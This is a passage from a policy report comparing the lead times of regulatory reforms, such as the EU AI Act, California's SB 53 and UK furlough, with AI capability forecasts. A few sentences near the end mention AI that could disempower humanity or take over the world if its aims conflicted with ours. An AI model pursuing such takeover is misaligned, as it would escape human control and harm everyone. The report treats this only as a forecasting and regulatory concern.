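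An emergency rule against an AI danger that experts forecast but nobody has yet observed could easily meet the same objection. The US mine safety regulator has had more success. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged any of them in court. Courts require less proof for its rules than for OSHA's. Its inspectors also visit every mine at least twice a year, so it has current evidence before an emergency starts. An AI regulator with regular access to companies' models would have a similar advantage.

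### Outside the United States

Much of what slows OSHA down is specific to American law, and some of it is specific to OSHA. Other governments do not need White House approval for a survey, and few have to prove to a court that every affected industry can afford a safety rule. Even within the United States, the Texas Workforce Commission (2024), a state employment agency, plans on 234 days for a standard rule and 171 if nobody comments. These are planned times, and the commission's rules are presumably simpler than a limit on a toxic chemical.

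Two changes to British regulations on embryo research took very different lengths of time, though both were made under the same law and regulator. In August 2000 an expert group recommended allowing embryo research into serious diseases. Both houses of Parliament had approved the change by January 2001, and it took effect that month. Approving the replacement of faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, took much longer. The health secretary asked for a scientific review in February 2011, and the regulations took effect in October 2015, after further reviews and two public consultations.

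Neither British rule went through a procedure like OSHA's, yet one still took more than four and a half years. Other countries can therefore expect to avoid some of the American delay, but not the time needed to study a new technology and persuade people to accept the rule. To estimate how long an AI rule will take, a government would do better to look at how long its own regulators' most technical rules took than to use OSHA's average.

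## AI laws and AI safety institutes so far

The first laws written for AI are recent, and official records give the dates of nearly every step. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, took the longest to prepare.

### The EU AI Act

In February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a white paper that proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, agreed on a text in December 2023. The Council gave its final approval in May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies had almost nothing to comply with that day, because each group of rules has its own start date. The table uses the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

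| Rules | Start date | Time since the white paper | Time since the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 4 years 11 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 5 years 5 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | 6 years 5 months | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 7 years 9 months | 6 years 7 months |
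| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 8 years 5 months | 7 years 3 months |

The lead time is 4 years and 11 months if it ends when the first bans became binding. But under the Commission's timetable, enforcement starts only in August 2026, a year and a half later.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The new dates for high-risk systems come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies.

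The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act passed. According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Starting the technical work early therefore wasn't enough to keep the original date.

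The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules, which are the Act's most demanding part, would start a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the governments preferred a fixed timeline, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Council adopted the law seven months after the proposal, on 29 June 2026, whereas the Act itself had taken three years to pass. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

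The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. The Omnibus did quickly add one rule, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, but it has applied since 2 December 2026.

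In December 2026, all nine bans apply, along with the duties for general-purpose models and the transparency rules. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. If it has put that type of system on the market by December 2027, it can keep selling it after that without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

AI became considerably more capable during this wait. In August 2024, the month the Act entered into force, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, and the best result it reported for its GPT-4o model was 33 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81 percent on the same test in November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the delay. This progress matters more for the rules on general-purpose models than for the high-risk rules, since a hiring tool can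 discriminate whether or not it can write software.

### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The 2021 bill sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A language model that can draft a contract or tutor a child has no single intended purpose, so the bill placed few requirements on the companies that build such models. National governments noticed this gap before most of the public did. A Council draft of November 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems, but mainly to exempt them. In December 2022 the governments reversed this and agreed that such systems should meet some of the high-risk requirements, but left the details for later.

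OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before that agreement. The subject was already on the agenda, but ChatGPT made it urgent. In June 2023 Parliament called for separate duties on the developers of large models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, but the negotiators agreed on them in December. Every provider has to document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

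These duties became binding two years and eight months after the governments' position of December 2022, about half the time the Act as a whole took from the white paper. The negotiators could add them to a bill already under consideration, as Congress did with drug safety in 1938. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, a year after they became binding.

Even so, the models changed faster than the text of the bill. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and guessing earns 25 percent. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model when the Commission published its bill, scored 44 percent. GPT-4 scored 86 percent in March 2023, nine months before the negotiators agreed on its developer's obligations.

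### California's two bills

California has regulated the same companies in less time and with a much narrower law. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and pay for yearly audits, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

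Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their June 2025 report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability for catastrophes.

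The lead time was one year and 11 months counting from SB 1047, or two years and four months counting from an outline bill that Wiener introduced in September 2023. Most of SB 1047 would have applied from January 2025, so the veto delayed regulation by a year. The veto may also have done harm by keeping some provisions out of the later law, but it is hard to judge how much they would have achieved because no developer has ever had to comply with them.

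METR measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In early 2024, the best models managed tasks of less than ten minutes. A few weeks before SB 53 took effect, Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of about five hours. SB 53 can adapt to this progress better than most laws because it requires developers to publish and follow their own safety tests, which they can change as the models improve. But letting developers choose their own tests also means they can choose easy ones and still comply.

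### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain began with an institute instead of a law. On 24 April 2023, the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which opened on 2 November during an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce was announced, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

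Ministers needed no new legislation, because the institute is part of a government department. GPT-4 came out six weeks before they announced the taskforce and was still the leading public model when the institute opened, a faster response than that of any legislature discussed here.

The institute can hire specialists, build tests, examine models that companies agree to share, publish its findings and warn ministers. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release, order a company to fix a fault or fine anyone. At Bletchley several leading companies agreed in principle to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given it access. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, though either company could have refused.

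A new government can undo what its predecessor created by executive decision. President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to tell the government about their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later. The British institute has survived a change of government. In July 2024 the new government said it would put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025.

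An institute of this kind is therefore a quick way to get the evidence and staff that a regulator would need, but it does not replace the regulator.

### Bills in the US Congress

Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. None has yet put general safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and the main proposals to do so are all unresolved.

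Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in September 2023 that would have required certain AI developers to hold a licence. Counting from then, federal reform has been pending for three years and three months. Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme, went to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025. Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, records no floor debate on the bill.

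In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, such a law could suspend parts of SB 53.

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and released in full on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’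 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would then need approval before releasing advanced systems to the public.

Under this bill, the companies rather than the public would have to wait while the new department wrote its rules. The wait could be long, since even the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau needed two and a half years to finish its main mortgage rule.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Democrats have since won both chambers. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the Senate was acting "too slowly", and proposed a select committee on AI. His letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) also suggests considering a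 ban on AI systems that improve themselves. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

A new Democratic majority would remove only some of the obstacles to a federal AI law. Bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, can veto bills until January 2029. A federal law before then would probably need his consent or many Republican votes.

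### Faster than older reforms?

In the table, the lead times for the two laws end when their first rules became binding, and the lead time for the institute ends when it first published results.

| Reform, start to first operation | Incubation | Enactment | Implementation | Lead time | Phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, February 2020 to February 2025 | 1 year 2 months | 3 years 1 month | 8 months | 4 years 11 months | 3 years 6 months, to August 2028 |
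| California's frontier AI law, February 2024 to January 2026 | None after the proposal | 1 year 8 months, including the veto | 3 months | 1 year 11 months | None for the main duties |
| UK AI Security Institute, April 2023 to May 2024 | None after the proposal | No law | 1 year 1 month | 1 year 1 month | None |
| US federal safety duties, from September 2023 | Pending | Pending | Pending | More than 3 years 3 months | Not known |

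The Kaplan-Meier median for these four is one year and 11 months, compared with five years for the four older regulators. The shorter median depends on counting the British institute, which does not enforce anything. Without it, the median is four years and 11 months, almost the same as for the older regulators.

Including China would also make AI regulation look faster, because it published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023 and they took effect that August. The recent dates of AI proposals already make regulation look faster, since hardly any government proposed a binding law on AI in general before 2020 and the slow reforms are all still pending.

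The quick measures also demand less of companies than the slow ones. California passed its law by dropping the provisions developers had fought hardest, and Britain set up its institute by giving it no legal powers. The EU's high-risk rules are closer in scale to the older reforms, with detailed requirements, technical standards and supervisors in 27 countries. If they start in December 2027 as planned, they will have taken seven years and nine months, eight months longer than Britain's embryo research regulator took.

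## Why some reforms were fast

On 20 March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and employers could claim the money 31 days later. If governments can act that quickly when they have to, pension reforms, tax reforms and AI laws may have taken so long only because nobody was in a hurry. A government could then wait for AI to cause trouble before responding. The strength of this argument for waiting depends on how much of each fast response was new.

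### Furlough in the United Kingdom

The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough, paid employers 80 percent of the wages of staff they sent home, up to £2,500 a month per employee. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, ran it. The dates come from the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020).

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since announcement |
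|---|---|---|
| 20 March | The government announces the scheme | 0 |
| 25 March | Parliament passes the Coronavirus Act, which lets the Treasury give HMRC the job | 5 |
| 15 April | The Treasury issues the formal direction | 26 |
| 20 April | Claims open | 31 |
| 30 April | HMRC has paid 99.8 percent of claims made by 23 April | 41 |

Tim Leunig, an adviser to the finance minister, thought of the scheme on his way to work, a few weeks after staff at the German embassy told him about Germany's version. HMRC had half a day to judge whether it could run the scheme. The audit office's dates show that the decision and the outline came within a week of the idea, but delivery took longer. Sarah Davies, who summarised a talk by Leunig for the research foundation Nesta, writes that the scheme went from idea to delivery in less than a week.

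Britain had no similar scheme to adapt and no plan for supporting jobs in a pandemic, although the Treasury had done some draft work on wage subsidies. The rules, the legal direction and the claims website were all new. HMRC's technology staff built the website in four weeks, when a major project normally takes them 18 to 21 months. They worked under an existing supplier contract, and officials skipped most of the usual business cases and comparisons of options.

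HMRC already had the payroll records. Since 2013 British employers have had to report each worker's pay when they pay it, so HMRC knew who had a job and what it paid. HMRC first set out this idea in July 2010, and in December that year the government planned to have every employer on the system by October 2013, according to WiredGov (2010). HMRC's *Real Time Information Programme Post Implementation Review report* calls the system the biggest change to payroll tax since 1944. More than 1.5 million employers had to switch, which cost HMRC £307 million and employers £292 million. The government built the system largely for Universal Credit, one of Britain's most delayed reforms, and the records it produced later made one of the country's fastest reforms possible.

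People for whom HMRC lacked up-to-date income records waited longer or got nothing. The government announced grants for the self-employed on 26 March, but claims didn't open until 13 May, 48 days later. HMRC had to rely on yearly tax returns for these grants, so about 200,000 people who had recently become self-employed could not claim. The National Audit Office estimates that, across both schemes, gaps in the tax records excluded 1.3 million people and deliberate policy choices excluded another 1.6 million. HMRC had planned to collect quarterly figures from the self-employed by 2019, which would have helped, but the project was years late.

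Furlough also lost money to error and fraud. HMRC's *Error and fraud in the COVID-19 schemes* (2023) puts the loss at 5.1 percent of spending, or about £3.5 billion, with a range of 3.0 to 7.8 percent. Most of the loss came from employers claiming for staff who were still working. There was very little organised crime, partly because only employers and workers already in the tax records could qualify.

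### Direct payments and unemployment benefits in the United States

The US Congress passed its main relief law, the CARES Act, on 27 March 2020. It gave most adults a payment of up to $1,200 and expanded unemployment benefits. Both measures became law on the same day, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, sent the first direct payments on 10 April 2020, two weeks after the law passed. It already had tax returns and bank details for most people, and it used benefit records to reach many others. It had made similar payments in 2008, when the first ones took about 10 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)* (2020). By the end of May 2020 it had sent 160 million payments, with 20 percent fewer staff than in 2008.

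About 12 million eligible people had filed no recent tax return and received none of the benefits that would have put them in the records, so they had to find out about the payment and register for it. One in 20 eligible people still had no payment after six months, according to Brookings (2021). The IRS took almost four months to send 90 percent of the first-round payments, but less than three weeks to send 90 percent of the second round, which Congress approved that December. The second round began going out two days after the law was enacted, according to GAO's *Stimulus Checks*.

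By reusing the 2008 procedures, the IRS also repeated their faults. It sent the first three batches of payments without checking for people who had died, as Tax Notes reported, and by the end of April it had sent $1.4 billion to dead people, according to Good Morning America. This was a small part of the total, since GAO puts all payments in the wrong amount or to the wrong person at around 2 percent.

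Unemployment benefits took longer. The states run them, and each had to change its own system while new claims rose to 10 times their usual level within three weeks. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) measured the average time from the law to a state's first payment under each of the three main programmes:

- A supplement of $600 a week for everyone on unemployment benefits took 25 days.
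- Benefits for the self-employed and others who normally do not qualify took 38 days.
- Thirteen extra weeks for people who had used up their normal benefits took 50 days.

The fastest state took three days to start a pandemic unemployment programme and the slowest took 111. The inspector general's auditors blamed old computer systems, too few staff, and federal guidance that state officials found late and unclear. They found a "clear correlation" between modern systems and faster first payments, as Nextgov's *Legacy tech hindered delivery of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, IG finds* (2021) reports.

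The 13 extra weeks of benefits were the slowest programme to start, though they should have been the easiest because the states had already paid these claimants before. States may have left the programme until last because people who had just lost their jobs would not need it for months. Either way, having existing systems did not guarantee speed when too few people were free to change them.

Fraud was far higher in unemployment benefits than in the direct payments. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that criminals and ineligible claimants took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. That range covers only fraud, while the British figure includes honest mistakes, so the real gap between the two countries is wider. The rate was highest in the programme for the self-employed. Congress had told states to accept applicants'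 own word about their work history, and GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024) found that only about 35 percent of the states surveyed were checking government identity documents in April 2020. That share peaked at 85 percent. Some states applied new checks only to new claims, so they kept paying fraudulent claims they had already approved.

| Programme | To first payment | Records the agency already had | Estimated losses |
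|---|---|---|---|
| UK furlough | Under 6 weeks from announcement | Pay of every employee, updated each payday | 5.1%, error and fraud |
| UK self-employed grants | About 7 to 8 weeks from announcement | Yearly tax returns | 5.2%, error and fraud |
| US direct payments | 2 weeks from the law | Tax returns, bank details, benefit records | About 2%, wrong amount or person |
| US benefits for the self-employed | 38 days from the law, on average | Often none | Above the 11–15% fraud rate for all unemployment benefits |

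Simple rules, along with better records, help explain why the direct payments were fast. The payments were nearly flat sums, and nobody had to prove that they had lost a job. The drawback of such simple rules is that much of the money goes to people who don't need it.

### The Department of Homeland Security

Even the Department of Homeland Security, which fits Polsby's acute type and is usually cited as a fast reform, took more than 16 months to open after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

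| Date | Event | Time since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | A member of the House introduces a bill for a homeland security agency, after a national commission recommends one | About 6 months before |
| 8 October 2001 | President Bush creates a White House office by executive order | 27 days |
| 26 October 2001 | Bush signs the Patriot Act, which widens surveillance powers | 45 days |
| 19 November 2001 | Bush signs a law putting airport screening under a new federal agency | 10 weeks |
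| 6 June 2002 | Bush proposes a department | 9 months |
| 25 November 2002 | Bush signs the law creating it | 14 months |
| 24 January 2003 | The department opens | 16 months |
| 1 March 2003 | Most of its 22 agencies move in | Almost 18 months |

Bush at first thought a White House office would be enough, which explains most of the delay in the first nine months. The House passed a bill seven weeks after he proposed the department. Although nobody in Congress doubted that the threat was real, the Senate then spent months arguing about how far the president could set aside union and civil service rules for the department's staff. It passed the bill only after Republicans had won the November 2002 elections.

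The Department of Homeland Security was formed mostly from existing agencies. Agencies such as the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Secret Service came with staff, budgets and legal powers, so the country had border guards throughout the delay. Merging them was new and went slowly. GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2003 and kept it there for a decade before narrowing its concern to the department's management.

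### Can a crisis create something new?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, argues that crises speed up the use of existing laws, forums and emergency procedures, but "rarely create them from scratch". The paper compares three crises. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments could respond together because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed. When the WannaCry cyberattack disrupted British hospitals in 2017, Britain had a new but credible cybersecurity centre to coordinate the response. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement, and countries mostly went their own way.

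Three crises are a small sample, and the paper is about international cooperation, where building institutions is especially hard. Britain had no furlough scheme before March 2020, but it already had the records, the tax authority and that authority's links with employers, so furlough is not the counterexample it appears to be. Of the nine other countries the audit office asked about, eight had a scheme they could adapt, and most of the nine moved faster than Britain. Similarly, Social Security deductions were already in place when Congress introduced wage withholding in 1943.

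Chatham House's account fits airport screening less well. Before the September 11 attacks, private companies screened passengers for the airlines. A law passed in November 2001 gave the government a year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport, and the new Transportation Security Administration met the deadline after hiring more than 50,000 people. A crisis can therefore produce a large new workforce in a year if spending has almost no limit, as in this case, where the cost of the main recruitment contract rose from about $104 million to more than $700 million.

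The airport screeners needed only 40 hours of training in a classroom and 60 on the job. Skilled staff take longer to train. In 2020 HMRC moved existing tax investigators onto furlough fraud instead of hiring new ones, because recruiting and training them would have taken up to 18 months. Inspectors who can test an advanced AI model are much more like HMRC's investigators than like the screeners.

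Prepared drafts also save time. Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to phase down a group of greenhouse gases used in cooling. The United States had led the drafting years earlier, so the text was ready when governments agreed to act. A ready draft would probably be even more valuable in a crisis, because public attention soon moves on.

### Would an AI crisis be similar?

Some AI crises might well get a fast response. If an AI system caused payment networks to fail in every major economy on the same day, governments would face a shared loss with an obvious cause, and they would have central banks to manage it. Chatham House thinks similar conditions helped in 2008.

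Mass unemployment caused by AI would probably start less clearly than the job losses of the pandemic. In March 2020 governments knew why people could not work, because they had closed the businesses themselves. If companies gradually hire fewer people, economists can argue for years about how much of the change is due to AI. Climate change has had no single day comparable to 20 March 2020, and Chatham House points to it as a crisis in which disputes about causes and costs have held back action.

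A dispute about causes would also make benefits harder to administer. For later rounds of the self-employed grants, HMRC asked claimants to confirm that they reasonably believed the pandemic would reduce their profits. The estimated rate of error and fraud in the grants rose from 3.2 percent in the first financial year to 10.1 percent in the second, and HMRC found that the new test had become the largest source of losses. It was hard to show afterwards what someone would have earned without the pandemic. An office that paid only people who had lost work to AI would have to answer the same kind of question about every claimant.

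Furlough also had a natural end. When a business reopened, it had to take its staff off the scheme before they could work. An employer that has automated a job has no reason to bring the worker back, so a similar scheme for workers displaced by AI could run indefinitely. Borrowing paid for the emergency programmes of 2020, but it would not be enough for a scheme with no end date, and the tax reforms that could replace it have taken much longer to put in place.

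Other AI crises could be over before a government has drafted anything. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. By then, some hospital trusts had shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. Four weeks is fast for a reform, but too slow for a crisis like this. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* notes that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents, and that countries have no common way of reporting them. The British AI Security Institute gives one government some of the necessary expertise, but it cannot order a company to shut a model down.

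Finally, governments may be convinced of a danger from AI before it has hurt anyone. If the US government acted on such a danger, courts could block its rules, as they have blocked some of OSHA's emergency standards.

### How much time could AI save?

AI may also speed up government. Existing systems can write software, summarise research and draft documents, and officials are likely to get better ones soon. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a January 2026 Pentagon directive that requires the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. If other agencies did the same, lead times measured before such tools existed could overstate how long future reforms will take.

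How much too long reforms take depends on which tasks take up the time. The table divides the work at each stage into tasks AI could plausibly speed up and tasks that would still take time.

| Stage | AI could speed up | Still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation | Reviewing evidence, modelling costs, drafting options | Trials that follow people for months, persuading parties and voters, waiting for elections |
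| Enactment | Drafting the bill and amendments, costing each compromise | Bargaining, votes in each chamber, consent from states or other countries |
| Writing rules | Analysing industry data, sorting comments, drafting replies | Comment periods, hearings, lawsuits |
| Implementation | Writing and testing software, preparing guidance, answering claimants | Collecting missing records, hiring inspectors, giving employers notice |
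| Phase-in | Very little | Scheduled steps, transitions by birth year |

Drafting and analysis are the easiest work to speed up, but they were seldom the main cause of delay in the cases above. Medicare was delayed for years by a lack of votes, and the British Pensions Commission's report waited for an election. Faster estimates of what each Indian state would lose from the new sales tax might have helped, but they would not have made the states trust the central government's promises of compensation.

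AI looks more promising for building computer systems. Computer problems delayed both Universal Credit and Sweden's pension accounts, and AI could reduce such delays. But in 2020 HMRC built the furlough website in four weeks without AI coding tools, when such a job would normally have taken 18 months or more. The website was simpler than most major projects, and officials had permission to skip steps and accept more fraud. This suggests that much of the usual time goes on approvals and checks. AI could prepare the paperwork for those too, although someone would still have to read it and take responsibility.

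Courts and notice periods would change least. A major US rule must wait 60 days before taking effect, however quickly the agency writes it. Even emergency rules usually involve answering comments, since agencies asked for them on 99 percent of the major interim final rules that GAO reviewed. Opponents will also have AI. US agencies can issue uncontroversial rules quickly as direct final rules, but they must withdraw a rule if anyone submits an adverse comment, which anyone with a chatbot can now write in a minute. Long, well-argued lawsuits will also become cheaper to prepare.

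Legislatures could save some of this time by setting limits and letting standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to review, as Enow suggests. That would avoid a new vote whenever the technology changes, but legislatures would first have to pass a law creating these bodies.

The invented wage insurance scheme had a lead time of 70 months. Suppose that 23 of those months went on work AI can do: six months of research and drafting before the bill, three months of drafting during its passage, and 14 months of designing rules and building software. If AI does this work 10 times faster, the 23 months become 2.3 and the lead time falls to about 49 months. If AI does it instantly, the lead time is 47 months. If the government could hand 40 months of the work to AI, the same tenfold speedup would cut the lead time to 34 months, but the extra 17 months would have to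 come from the bargaining, the votes or the notice to employers.

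## What current AI forecasts say about the time available

If the government in that last example started work in December 2026 and took 34 months, it would make its first wage insurance payment in October 2029. Some forecasters think AI may well be able to do all white-collar work by then. Others think there is a 50% chance that AI will not transform society until after 2038. These forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different things.

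### How to turn a forecast into a window

A planner needs to know four things about a forecast: the threshold, the probability attached to each date, the conditions the forecaster assumes, and when the forecaster made it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives all four. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

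| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Length of the 80% window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years 3 months |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years 4 months |

The three forecasts share a model and much of their evidence. Their median dates are only about two years apart, but their 90 percent dates are 40 years apart. The 90 percent dates matter to anyone deciding whether a slow reform is still worth starting.

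All three forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group had not made this clear before. Its published notes implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some members assumed there would be none. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs a forecast that assumes no intervention, but a pensions ministry needs to know what will actually happen, and any chance of a slowdown makes the expected date later.

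It can be hard to say when AI crossed a threshold, even after the event. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR had access to extensive private data, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes only that it is "plausible" that the company's models of 15 July 2026 had already crossed this threshold.

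### The forecast of 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November 2026. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

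Their main reason was a study that METR had released five days earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

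Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. The calculation is roughly that METR's central estimate of the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9, and 80 percent of that increase is about 0.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of the group's model.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. It comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

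With a pace of 1.4, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A speed-up of about 1.3 would therefore have given him little reason to change his forecast.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also secret. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the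 evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated and how much faster staff say AI makes them. Its central estimates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these estimates adds only a little confidence, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company and one is a simplified version of another. The AI Futures Project published the work quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors, though it doubts that any would change the main conclusions.

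Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found METR's results unsurprising but thinks the new forecast goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development.

### Wider and later forecasts

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should hold a narrow forecast. He forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", loosely defined as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent window runs from three to 100 years ahead (about 2029 to 2126). He gives about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within five years.

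Ord argues for such a wide range mainly because well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast requires great confidence that one's equals are wrong. His other main argument is that many of these people have wide ranges themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts was 2030, but he gave it only a 27 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after 2050. Ord thinks almost anyone who hears a forecast of "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

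Ord wrote before METR's study, which is a reason to put more weight on the early part of his range. The case for discarding the late part is weaker, because informed people still disagree about how to interpret the study.

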